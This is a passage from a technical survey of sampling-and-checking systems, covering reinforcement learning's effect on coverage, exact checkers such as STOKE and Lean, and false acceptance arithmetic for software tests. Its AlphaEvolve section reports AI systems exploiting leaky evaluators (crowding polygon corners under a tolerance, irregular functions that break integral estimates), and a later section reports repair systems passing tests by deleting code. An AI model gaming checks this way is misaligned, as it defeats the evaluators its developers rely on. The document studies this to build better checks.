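| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model's abilities limit the trained model's. They found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, does raise coverage.

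In theory, this kind of training need not reduce coverage at all. Wu and colleagues analyse an idealised version that multiplies the odds of a correct answer on each problem by some factor w greater than 1. The success rate then goes from p to

wp / (1 − p + wp)

With w = 100, a success rate of 0.001 becomes 0.091, and 95% coverage takes 32 samples instead of 3,000. A success rate of zero stays at zero, and no success rate falls. The measured losses must therefore come from differences between real training and this ideal. For example, real training uses only a few attempts at each problem, and an update made for one problem also changes the model's behaviour on others.

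Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object to how Yue and colleagues measured coverage, because a base model may reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, and more samples give it more chances to do so. When Wen and colleagues counted a solution only if another language model also judged its reasoning correct, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model at every sample size up to 1,024.

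The objection is reasonable for AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have p = 0.001 and reach 23% coverage with 256 samples and 64% with 1,024. But Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on some of the hardest problems. In the grade-school set, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 problems they checked, and the trained model to 23. They found the same crossover in programming, where passing a full set of unit tests by luck is very unlikely. Guessing may explain some of the base models' advantage in mathematics, but probably not in programming. The model that judged the reasoning is also an imperfect evaluator, and even rare false acceptances matter over 1,024 samples.

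Wu and colleagues compared the problems each model solved with those its base model solved, using up to 16,384 samples per problem. Losses exceeded gains in all eight comparisons. ProRL-1.5B-v2, a heavily trained 1.5-billion-parameter model, solved 48 problems that its base model never solved, but lost 175 that the base model had solved. Chance produces some gains and losses among rarely solved problems, but it would not make the losses consistently larger. The imbalance was much smaller in the larger models. One 14-billion-parameter model gained 16 problems and lost 23.

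Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that coverage falls but dispute its implications. Training usually samples about eight attempts per problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate coverage with 256 samples is already nearly 100%. Further training on that problem cannot raise its coverage, but it keeps concentrating the model on a few solutions. They calculate that training on a problem with no successes in eight attempts contributes about 32 times as much to coverage as training on a problem with one.

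Their experiments support this account. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, single-sample accuracy on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage with 256 samples fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern on new problems. Over the first 150 training steps, accuracy rose 14.9 points and coverage fell 0.8 points. Over the next 300, accuracy rose 3.2 points and coverage fell 4.4. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained only on problems with no successes, coverage rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

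*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard training cannot move past the base model's limits because problems beyond those limits offer no successful reasoning to reinforce. Chen, Zheng and colleagues' version avoids this by making the sampled wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for everything else. But the gains from their full method were modest. With 256 samples, it solved three more of the 30 AIME 2025 problems than the base model, and coverage on three other benchmarks changed by 0.4 points or less.

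They also report that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training. This does not show that the model acquired a new ability, because 256 failures are consistent with a success rate as high as 1.2%. The evidence against new abilities is also limited. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes 29 grade-school problems that a model answered correctly only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples, but these problems were easy for it, with a success rate of 23.5% per sample, so the result is weak evidence about problems at the edge of a model's ability.

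In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) kept most of the accuracy gain from training without the loss of coverage. On 120 AIME problems, their trained model had a single-sample accuracy of 19.8%, against 10.3% for its base model, but with 256 samples both had about 61% coverage. They then generated solutions with the base model, substituting the trained model's top-ranked token wherever it differed from the base model's, at about 4% of positions. This hybrid had 19.0% accuracy with one sample and 67.5% coverage with 256. Choosing one of the two models at random to write each whole solution, in proportions that gave the same accuracy, reached only 61.45% coverage.

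The trained model's choices were therefore useful for coverage even though its own coverage was no better than the base model's. The hybrid's lead over the base model could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 10.7 points. The hybrid also has to run both models for every token. For a system that returns a single sample, the trained model is clearly the better generator. With an exact checker and hundreds of samples, the base model or an early training checkpoint may be better, at least for the open models tested here, which had up to 32 billion parameters.

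## Exact checkers and what they leave unchecked

An exact checker never accepts a candidate that violates its stated specification, so its false acceptance rate f is zero. The precision formula then gives

precision = τp / (τp + 0) = 1

whenever τ and p are above zero. Accepted answers from a generator that succeeds once in a billion tries are as reliable as those from one that succeeds half the time. This is the strongest case for a crude generator, because a low success rate costs only time and money.

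The cost is easy to write down if samples are independent. Getting one accepted answer takes 1/(τp) candidates on average. If each costs g to generate and v to check, the expected cost is (g + v)/(τp). Exact checks are often slow, so designers put a cheap test in front. If the test costs t, passes every correct candidate and lets through a share s of all candidates, the expected cost becomes

(g + t + sv) / (τp)

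When s is tiny, the system can afford a very slow exact check, because few candidates reach it.

### Superoptimization

Superoptimization is the search for the fastest sequence of machine instructions that does the same job as a given sequence. The original program serves as the specification, so nobody has to write one. According to *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012), the first superoptimizer enumerated sequences in order of length and took the first that matched the original on a set of test inputs. It could handle up to 12 instructions, but only by choosing from 10 to 15 kinds of instruction. The 64-bit X86 processors in ordinary computers have nearly 400, which gives about 4 × 10^28 ways to choose the kinds of instruction in an 11-instruction program, even before choosing registers.

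Schkufza and colleagues built STOKE, which makes random edits instead of enumerating. It works on code without loops:

1. STOKE runs the original program on 32 random inputs and records the outputs.
2. It starts from a random sequence of instructions and makes a random edit, such as swapping two instructions or replacing one.
3. It runs the edited program on the same inputs. The cost c is the number of wrong output bits, plus penalties for errors such as crashes.
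4. It keeps the edit if the cost does not rise. If the cost rises from c to c*, it keeps the edit with probability e^(−β(c* − c)). With STOKE's setting of β = 0.1, an edit that adds ten wrong bits survives 37% of the time, which helps the search escape dead ends.
5. When the cost reaches zero, a theorem prover looks for any starting state of the machine from which the two programs would produce different results. If there is none, the programs are equivalent. If the prover finds one, STOKE adds it to the tests and continues.
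6. A second search starts from the original and any equivalent programs found so far, and looks for faster versions.

STOKE could run almost 500,000 tests per second but well under 100 equivalence checks, so using the theorem prover on every edit would have made the search far too slow. STOKE found an 11-instruction version of Montgomery multiplication, a routine in the OpenSSL cryptography library. It ran 1.6 times as fast as the gcc compiler's output at full optimization, and slightly faster than an expert's handwritten code.

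The theorem prover keeps f at zero but sometimes rejects correct programs. To save time, it treats 64-bit multiplication as an unknown function that always returns the same result for the same inputs, so it cannot confirm that multiplying a number by two gives the same result as adding the number to itself. These rejections lower τ, so the search may need more candidates, and it will miss any improvement that depends on such a substitution. The prover also checks only equivalence, not speed. STOKE estimates speed by adding up typical instruction times, then runs the best few programs to find the fastest.

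An exact check does not make a correct program easier to find. STOKE's search also needs tests that give credit for partly correct programs. An early version of the scoring gave credit only for correct bits in the right register, and a revised version also gave credit for correct values in the wrong register. In the time the search needed to find a correct program with the revised scoring, it did barely better than random search with the early scoring. Even the revised scoring fails on some tasks. When the task is to round numbers up to the next power of two, each correct output has only one nonzero bit, so a program that always returns zero scores as almost correct, and the search has no partial progress to build on. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) changes the generator instead, by training the probabilities of STOKE's edits so that the search finds programs that run faster within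 a fixed number of steps.

### Counterexample-guided synthesis

STOKE's fifth step is an example of counterexample-guided synthesis. In this method, a generator looks for a program that passes every test collected so far, then a verifier looks for an input on which that program violates the specification. Any such input becomes a new test. If none exists, the program is correct and the search ends.

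The odd-elements problem from HumanEval shows how this helps. A program that added up the single-digit numbers in even positions was wrong but passed all three tests. A verifier with a formal definition of the task could return the list [2], for which the program gives 2 instead of 0. Once [2] is added to the tests, the generator can no longer propose this program or any other that makes the same mistake on that list. Each round removes at least one wrong program, so the search must end if the number of possible programs is finite. It usually takes far fewer rounds than there are programs. Schkufza and colleagues needed few failed equivalence checks to build tests that reliably predicted success.

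Random tests alone are a poor substitute for the verifier. A program that is wrong on a fraction δ of inputs passes m random tests with probability (1 − δ)^m, so one that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes 32 tests 72% of the time. A program that is wrong on only one 64-bit number will pass almost any random test set, but a theorem prover that reasons about all inputs together can find the error.

### Proof checkers

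A proof checker does for mathematics what STOKE's theorem prover does for short programs. The generator writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the checker confirms that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Readers who trust the checker need to read only the theorem and its definitions, no matter how long the proof is or who or what wrote it.

A recent example concerns polyhedra, shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. The diameter of a polyhedron is the largest number of edges needed to get from one corner to another. A cube has six faces, three dimensions and a diameter of three. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that a polyhedron with n faces in d dimensions never has a diameter greater than n − d. Huiberts recounts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010 with a diameter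 of 1.05(n − d). The question then became whether some polynomial in n and d always bounds the diameter, as the polynomial Hirsch conjecture proposes.

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false, as Kalai reported in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026). OpenAI released the disproof on November 24, 2026. An internal model wrote the 57-page paper, and Lean checked the proofs. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing time the work took or how much researchers steered it. The model's success rate is therefore unknown, which matters to anyone who wants to repeat the method on another problem but does not affect whether the proof is right.

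Some results are easy to check even without a proof assistant. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reports that in July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture with a counterexample of 216 characters. The conjecture says that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches space near each point, is a nonzero constant. Checking a counterexample takes only algebra. One calculation shows that the determinant is a nonzero constant, and another shows that two different inputs give the same output, so the map has no inverse.

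Some other AI-written mathematics has not been checked exactly. As of October 7, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 188 papers by an internal OpenAI model. Only some have Lean versions, and OpenAI warns that some of the others could have issues. Until someone formalizes the papers without Lean versions, their evaluators are human readers or other models, and both make mistakes.

Proof checkers also work on software, but a theorem covers only the property it states. For example, a proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size does not cover larger inputs or any other kind of mistake.

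### Flood and Harvest

A proof checker confirms that a theorem is true, but not that anyone wanted to know it. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Flood and Harvest*, work out what this means for a generator that can run forever. Their model uses three sets, each inside the one before:

- F contains every statement that the checker would accept.
- H contains the valuable statements in F. The generator is never told which these are.
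- C contains the valuable statements already in the literature, which the generator sees one at a time.

An output is false if it is outside F, valuable if it is in H, and trivial if it is in F but not in H.

With an exact checker, the generator can propose everything in F that it has not already seen. It never proposes a false statement, and it misses nothing valuable because H lies inside F. Li and colleagues prove that without the checker there are cases where no generator can achieve both. But this exhaustive generator also proposes all the trivial statements. To show how easy these are to produce, Li and colleagues had a short script write and verify an equation that involves the gamma function, the golden ratio and the zeta function but amounts to 1 + 1 = 2.

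A more selective generator proposes statements one at a time and tries to avoid trivial ones. Let α be the share of H that the literature contains. For a family of hard cases, Li and colleagues find the largest share of H that a generator can guarantee to propose before seeing it in the literature:

| Trivial statements allowed | Largest guaranteed share of H | If α = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many | α/2 | 10% |
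| Infinitely many | 1 − α/2 | 90% |

The generator has to propose endless trivia because the literature is consistent with more than one possible H. A statement outside the literature may be valuable under one possible H and trivial under another, and the checker accepts it either way. The generator can therefore cover what the literature leaves out only by proposing statements that may turn out to be trivial. The factor of one half in α/2 arises because, in the worst case, half of what the literature contains appears there before the generator has proposed it.

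A generator can produce infinitely many trivial statements while their share of its output shrinks towards zero. About √N trivial statements among the first N are enough, or 1,000 in the first million. In one model of mathematics that Li and colleagues study, the valuable share of the selective generator's output approaches 100%, while the exhaustive generator's falls towards zero.

These theorems describe worst cases and put no limit on how long the generator takes. They also assume that the generator learns about value only from valuable examples. Li and colleagues cite an earlier result that a generator can cover every unseen valuable statement with only finitely many errors if it also gets examples of what falls outside H. A mathematician who marks some outputs as worthless would therefore supply information that no proof checker can.

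### The specification gap

Unwanted theorems are one kind of specification gap, and the evaluator's error rates can measure such gaps if a candidate counts as correct only when it does what the user wants. The false-positive rate f is then the share of incorrect candidates that the checker accepts. This f can be positive even if the checker never accepts a candidate that violates its own specification.

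A gap between the specification and what the user wants does most harm when the generator is crude. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is what the user wants, and one in 1,000 of the rest meets the specification anyway. About half the accepted candidates are then wrong, and drawing more samples does not change that fraction. If half of all candidates were what the user wanted, only 0.1% of accepted ones would be wrong. An exact checker therefore guarantees perfect precision at any success rate p only if the specification is right.

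### 700 Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini model, on the 700 problems the site then listed as open (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*). Aletheia's evaluator was a language model that read proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, so it was not an exact checker. It passed 212 answers. Mathematicians graded 200 of these and judged the other 12 too ambiguous to grade, often because the question was open-ended.

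| | Answers | Share of 700 problems | Share of 212 passed | Share of 200 graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technically correct | 63 | 9.0% | 29.7% | 31.5% |
| Answered the intended question | 13 | 1.9% | 6.1% | 6.5% |

The paper's percentages are based on the 200 graded answers. Most of the first-round graders were not specialists in the field, and the team prioritized speed over accuracy at that stage, so some of the 137 answers they marked as flawed may have been right. Nobody graded the 488 answers that the evaluator did not pass, so the study measures the evaluator's precision but not its τ or f.

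Of the 187 graded answers that failed, 137 had incorrect mathematics, which an exact checker would have rejected. The other 50 were mathematically correct but addressed a question that Erdős had not meant to ask. A checker that accepted exactly the 63 mathematically correct answers would have had perfect precision by its own specification, yet only 13 of them (21%) answered the intended question.

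Most of the misreadings came from technical terms with several accepted meanings. Bloom's site specifies the meanings it uses, but the team had not given them to Aletheia. Other problems were misstated, either on the website or in Erdős's papers. For problem 75, Aletheia solved a nontrivial question that the site had copied accurately from a 1995 paper. Outside experts then pointed out that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper.

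Open problems probably make this worse. A problem that has stayed open is usually hard under its intended reading, but a mistaken reading often makes it trivial, so the generator succeeds much more often on the mistaken reading. Correct proofs of the wrong statement then outnumber proofs of the right one, even if most of Aletheia's attempts used the intended reading.

Translating a problem into Lean would force someone to choose a definition for each term, but not necessarily the one Erdős had in mind. Feng and colleagues argue that an expert still has to judge whether a formally verified proof addresses the intended question. They found that making this judgment and searching the literature for earlier solutions were harder than checking the proofs. Of the 13 answers that passed, eight were to problems already solved in the literature. The other five appeared to be new, although three of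 them solved only part of a problem.

### AlphaEvolve and leaky numerical checks

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model rewrites computer programs and an evaluator scores what they produce. High-scoring programs are then rewritten further. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, used it on 67 mathematical problems. In most cases the evaluator was ordinary code that computed a number. Such code applies its rules exactly, but the rules may differ from the mathematics they are supposed to represent. AlphaEvolve repeatedly found these differences, and the researchers call this a "cheating phenomenon".

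One problem is whether every convex polygon has a corner with no four other corners at the same distance from it. The researchers wanted a counterexample, a convex polygon in which every corner has four others at the same distance from it. Computers store most numbers only approximately, so the first evaluator treated distances as equal if they differed by less than a small tolerance. Tao (2025), one of the researchers, reports in *math discovery at scale* that AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place. If two corners are a distance ε apart, their distances from any third corner differ by at most ε, so a small enough ε satisfies any fixed tolerance.

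The repaired evaluator held the polygon's overall size constant and divided each corner's error by the square of the shortest side, so crowding corners together made the score worse. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every corner had three others at the same distance from it, which mathematicians already knew to be possible, but it found none with four.

A checker can safely tolerate small errors when a theorem guarantees that an exact solution exists near any candidate it accepts. The kissing number is the largest number of non-overlapping spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. When the total overlap in one of AlphaEvolve's arrangements was below about 10^−20, the researchers could prove that an arrangement with no overlap existed nearby. This raised the best known lower bound in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593.

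On one inequality, AlphaEvolve also exploited an evaluator that estimated integrals from a finite number of points. It could propose any function, and it always ended up with a wildly irregular one that made the estimate wrong and the score impossibly high. Georgiev and colleagues never repaired this evaluator, but they say they would now allow only bounded step functions with steps of fixed width. The integral in this problem would then vary linearly between grid points, so its minimum would lie at one of them, and a computer could calculate it from finite sums. The same restriction had worked on related problems, where AlphaEvolve improved several known bounds.

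The moving sofa problem is to find the largest shape that can get around a corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve described the route as a list of positions, so a shape could fit at each position but cut through a wall in between. The researchers therefore counted only the parts of the shape that they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout. For a three-dimensional version, they estimate the volume of AlphaEvolve's best shape at 1.84 but can guarantee only 1.81, which is still above their estimate of 1.77 for the best earlier design. Like STOKE's theorem prover, this evaluator avoids false acceptances by underrating some good candidates.

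Exact arithmetic avoids rounding errors, but it is slow. For one problem in Fourier analysis, the researchers compared a fast evaluator that used approximate numbers with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) uses both kinds of arithmetic. The exponent ω is the smallest number for which some algorithm can multiply two n × n matrices in roughly n^ω steps. AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that searched for a lower upper bound on ω using approximate numbers, and each version took about five hours to run on a graphics processor. The researchers then rounded the best solution to fractions, recalculated everything exactly and replaced each logarithm with a fraction chosen to keep the bound valid. As in STOKE, a faster, less reliable evaluator guides the search, and an exact one checks the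 result.

Some exploits come from the way an objective combines several goals. If the objective is the score minus w times a penalty for breaking the rules, breaking them raises the objective whenever the score rises by more than w times the penalty. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, recommends a much larger w and, if that fails, explicit instructions in the problem description. Georgiev and colleagues sometimes made the penalty infinite. When AlphaEvolve had to pack squares into a larger square, any overlap gave a score of minus infinity, which no improvement elsewhere in the packing could offset.

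An unexpected score can also mean that the researchers were wrong. In a problem about the roots of polynomials, they thought they knew exactly which pairs of constants made an inequality true, and used AlphaEvolve to search for polynomials that would rule out the rest. It ruled out fewer pairs than they expected. When they looked at the polynomials it had found, they realized that they had overlooked a consequence of the condition that the roots sum to zero. From this they conjectured two stronger inequalities, and another mathematician later proved both.

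## Pass-or-fail evaluators that sometimes accept wrong answers

Few tasks come with an exact checker for what the user wants. Most systems rely on software tests, a language model's verdict or some other check that occasionally accepts a wrong answer. The false acceptance rate f is then above zero, so a low success rate p makes the accepted answer less likely to be correct, as well as slower to arrive.

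### The success formula

Consider a system that draws candidates one at a time, returns the first one that the evaluator accepts, and gives up after N. For each candidate, let a be the probability that it is correct and the evaluator accepts it, and let s be the probability that the evaluator accepts it at all:

a = τp

s = τp + f(1 − p)

The system succeeds on its kth try if the evaluator rejects the first k − 1 candidates and then accepts a correct one. The probability of this is (1 − s)^(k−1) × a. Adding these probabilities for k from 1 to N gives a geometric series with the sum

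S_N = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

Iyengar proves that the same formula holds when a system draws all N candidates first and then picks an accepted one at random. This is the same as shuffling the candidates and taking the first accepted one, and shuffling independent candidates doesn't change the result.

The factor 1 − (1 − s)^N is the chance that the evaluator accepts at least one of the N candidates, and a/s is the precision. As N grows, S_N rises towards a/s but never exceeds it.

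False acceptances have little effect on the success probability when N is small. Iyengar shows that they lower it by at most N × f, compared with an evaluator that has the same τ but never accepts a wrong answer. With ten samples and f = 0.001, the loss is at most one percentage point.

At large N, false accepts can determine the result. Suppose p = 0.001, f = 0.01 and τ = 1, so precision is 9.1%. After 270 samples, coverage is 24% and the system's chance of success is 8.6%. After 3,000 samples, coverage is 95%, but the chance of success is still only 9.1%, because the system has usually returned a wrong candidate before it generates a correct one.

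The limit over a benchmark is the average of the precision on each problem, and f can vary between problems as much as p does. Iyengar ran 80,403 CodeContests programs on the public tests from the problem statements and then on the full test suites. On most problems the public tests accepted no wrong programs, but on some the false acceptance rate was high.

A power law fitted to a small experiment doesn't account for this limit, so it keeps predicting growth after accuracy has levelled off. In Iyengar's simulations, the power law missed the true success rate by 7.6 points on average at sample counts up to 8,192, while the success formula missed it by 1.9. The gap was much smaller with the real CodeContests tests, where the power law missed by 2.8 points and the formula by 2.1.

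### The odds rule

The precision limit is easier to work with as odds, meaning the ratio of correct to wrong answers among those accepted:

precision / (1 − precision) = τp / (f(1 − p)) = [p / (1 − p)] × [τ / f]

The first bracket is the odds that a candidate is correct before the evaluator checks it. The second is the factor by which an acceptance multiplies those odds. When p is small, 1 − p is close to 1, so if a generator is correct one-tenth as often, the evaluator's false acceptance rate must be about ten times lower to keep the same precision.

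The table assumes that the evaluator accepts every correct candidate (τ = 1).

| p | f | Odds that an accepted answer is correct | Precision | Samples to reach 95% of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 to 1 | 50% | about 150 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 to 10 | 9% | about 270 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 10 to 1 | 91% | about 2,700 |

For 95% of accepted answers to be correct, the evaluator's rate of accepting wrong candidates has to be about 1/19 of the generator's success rate. If the generator succeeds once in 1,000 tries, the evaluator can accept no more than about one in 19,000 wrong candidates. A cruder generator therefore needs both more samples and a better evaluator.

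A stricter evaluator is worthwhile at large N if it reduces f by a larger factor than τ. Suppose a tougher test suite rejects half of the correct programs that used to pass but cuts false acceptances to a tenth. The odds that a passing program is correct improve fivefold, but the system needs about twice as many samples to find a correct program that passes.

The same arithmetic applies to training data, which developers often build by sampling solutions from a model and keeping those that an evaluator accepts. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) differentiates the precision formula to show that, with f fixed, the share of wrong solutions among those kept rises as the model's ability falls. Heavy sampling makes this worse because it adds solutions to hard problems that would have yielded none at small N, and those solutions are the most likely to be wrong.

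### When a weak model cannot catch up

As Stroebl and colleagues point out, a weak model can match one sample from a strong model only if its precision exceeds the strong model's success rate. Write p_w and p_s for the success rates of the weak and strong models on a problem. By the odds rule, the condition is

τ / f > [p_s / (1 − p_s)] / [p_w / (1 − p_w)]

If the strong model succeeds 90% of the time and the weak one 50%, the right-hand side is 9, so with τ = 1 the evaluator must accept fewer than 11% of wrong candidates. If the weak model succeeds only 10% of the time, the right-hand side is 81, and the evaluator must accept fewer than 1.2% of wrong candidates.

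Stroebl and colleagues used HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to find out whether ordinary software tests are good enough. These benchmarks add many more tests to HumanEval and the similar MBPP. The researchers used the original tests as the evaluator and counted a program as correct only if it also passed the additional ones. The models, all available in 2024, ranged from Vicuna-7B to GPT-4o. Each wrote at least 200 programs per problem on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

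On both benchmarks, precision rose almost linearly with single-sample accuracy, and the weaker models' precision was below GPT-4o's single-sample accuracy. A subset of problems with poor tests caused most of the effect. Precision was below 90% on 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ problems analyzed and 128 of the 321 MBPP+ problems. For example, one program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also converted decimals to integers. It passed because the original tests contained only integers.

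These results depend on the tests as much as on the models. A better test suite lowers f, and the weak models would catch up if f were low enough. However, the comparison lets only the weak model use the tests. A strong model that could also discard programs that fail them would be harder to match.

### Why the best number of tries can be small

On a given problem, more samples never lower the chance of returning a correct answer, but they also raise the chance of returning a wrong one. With a correct answer again scored as 1, a wrong one as −L and no answer as 0, the expected reward is

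(1 − (1 − s)^N) × (precision − L(1 − precision))

The second factor does not depend on N, so if the user knows the rates for a problem and computation is free, the best policy is either to keep sampling until something passes or not to sample at all.

Yet when Stroebl and colleagues measured the reward on HumanEval+, the best number of tries was usually small. At L = 4, it was five or fewer for all four models they tested, from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. This happens because the user doesn't know how hard each problem is. Each rejection is evidence that the problem is hard, and an accepted answer to a hard problem is less likely to be correct.

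A simplified model in the same paper illustrates this with rates measured for Llama 3.1 8B. In the model, 58% of problems are easy, with p = 0.87, and 42% are hard, with p = 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, so precision is 96% on an easy problem and 37% on a hard one. The table shows when each further try is worthwhile if all earlier ones failed the tests.

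| Try | Chance that the problem is hard | Worth making if L is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 83% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 97% | 0.7 |
| Much later tries | nearly 100% | 0.6 |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good (L = 1), the best number of tries is two. If it does twice as much harm (L = 2), the best number is one, and if it does ten times as much (L = 10), it is better not to try at all.

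Code Llama and Cohere's Command models fit this pattern less well. The share of their accepted programs that was wrong rose slowly with the number of tries, which made many more tries worthwhile when L was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

### Are a weak generator's mistakes easier to catch?

The evidence so far counts against weak generators, but one study seems to favour them. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that evaluators detect a weak generator's mistakes more easily than a strong one's. The study used 15 language models as both generators and evaluators on about 4,400 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. The evaluator saw a question and a worked solution, but not the correct answer, and reasoned about the solution before judging it correct or incorrect.

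In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. To keep the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues used only problems on which every generator had given at least one wrong answer. They attribute the difference to the kinds of mistakes the models make. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other errors that are easy to spot, while a strong model may miss a case early on and then reason consistently to a wrong answer.

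This does not contradict the results on software tests, because Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted answers that are wrong, not the share of wrong answers that the evaluator accepts. With τ = 1, a generator with p = 0.1 and f = 0.05 has a precision of 69%, and one with p = 0.6 and f = 0.2 has a precision of 88%. The second generator has higher precision even though its false acceptance rate is four times as high, because the odds that a candidate is correct are 13.5 times as high (3:2 instead of 1:9).

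Stroebl and colleagues' samples show both effects. In Iyengar's reanalysis of them, the share of wrong programs that passed the original HumanEval tests was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o. A test suite that works well on a weak model's programs may therefore work badly on a strong model's, so developers need to measure f again whenever they change the generator. If the evaluator gives scores, they can compensate by raising the pass mark, but they can't do this with a fixed set of pass-or-fail tests.

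A higher f for strong generators also narrows the gap between strong and weak ones. Suppose Llama-3.1-8B answers 50% of a set of questions correctly and Qwen3-32B answers 80%. If Qwen2.5-72B filters both with the false acceptance rates above and accepts every correct answer, precision is 76% for the weak model and 83% for the strong one, so filtering shrinks the gap from 30 points to 7.

Zhou and colleagues saw something similar with two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. On 181 mathematics problems that models solved 70% to 80% of the time on average, the 27-billion-parameter version led the 9-billion one by 10.3 points. Its lead fell to 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. Filtering closed less of the gap over the full sets of questions, between 30% and 50% for most pairs of models. Evaluators help weak generators more than strong ones, but in these experiments that usually wasn't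 enough to put the weak generator ahead.

### Filtering a million programs

AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, had very weak tests to work with, usually just the one or two examples in the problem statement. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022), the system generated up to a million programs per problem but could submit only ten. To choose the ten, it first discarded every program that failed the example tests. This removed about 99% of the programs but could still leave tens of thousands. On about a tenth of the problems, no program passed.

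Passing the examples is weak evidence that a program is correct. Suppose 10,000 of a million programs pass and 100 of these are correct. Ten programs picked at random from the 10,000 would include a correct one only about 10% of the time.

AlphaCode therefore compared how the surviving programs behaved on new test inputs written by a separate model. Nobody knew the right outputs, so these tests could not show whether a program was correct, but AlphaCode could group programs that produced the same outputs. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group. This worked better than the alternatives the researchers tried, probably because correct programs produce the same outputs, while incorrect ones fail in many different ways. The best version solved 34.2% of new contest problems within its ten submissions.

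Li and colleagues also checked whether the benchmarks' own tests graded such programs reliably. From each benchmark, they took 50 problems that a one-billion-parameter model had apparently solved and read one passing program per problem.

| Benchmark | Samples per problem | Average tests per problem | Passing programs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 200 | 8 | 30% |
| APPS | 10,000 | 21 | 60% |
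| CodeContests, original tests | 1,000,000 | 12 | 62% |
| CodeContests, improved tests | 1,000,000 | 204 | 4% |

"Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode" improved the CodeContests tests by altering existing inputs, for example by swapping characters, and keeping an altered input only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output for it. It also dropped problems that still had too few tests. The share of passing programs that were correct rose from about 38% to 96%. The improved tests were still poor at catching slow programs. Of the programs that passed, 42% gave correct answers but would have failed in a contest because they took too long.

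### Patches that pass the tests

Researchers in automatic program repair had run into the same difficulty several years earlier. A repair system starts with a program that fails at least one of its tests, tries many small changes, and accepts any patch that makes the program pass them all. GenProg, a well-known repair system, evolved its patches by random variation and selection. Its developers reported that it repaired 55 of 105 defects in real software.

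Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) found in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* that GenProg had correctly repaired only two of the 55 defects it was reported to have fixed. For 37 of the 55, none of the patches even produced the right outputs on the tests that GenProg had used. Some of the test scripts checked only whether the program reported an error when it exited, and ignored its output.

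Of 110 GenProg patches that passed the tests, 104 were equivalent to deleting some code or leaving a function early. Some of these patches opened security holes. Qi and colleagues built Kali, which can only delete code or make the program skip it. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 defects, compared with 18 for GenProg, and correct patches for three, compared with two. Deleting code can pass the tests because test suites written for human programmers leave many features lightly tested, and a programmer would rarely fix a bug by removing the feature.

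Qi and colleagues then corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches and reran GenProg on the defects it had patched wrongly. This time it produced no patches. The weak tests had hidden a coverage failure, which probably occurred because GenProg could not make the necessary changes. The search space of a later system, SPR, contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but only three of those patches were in GenProg's search space.

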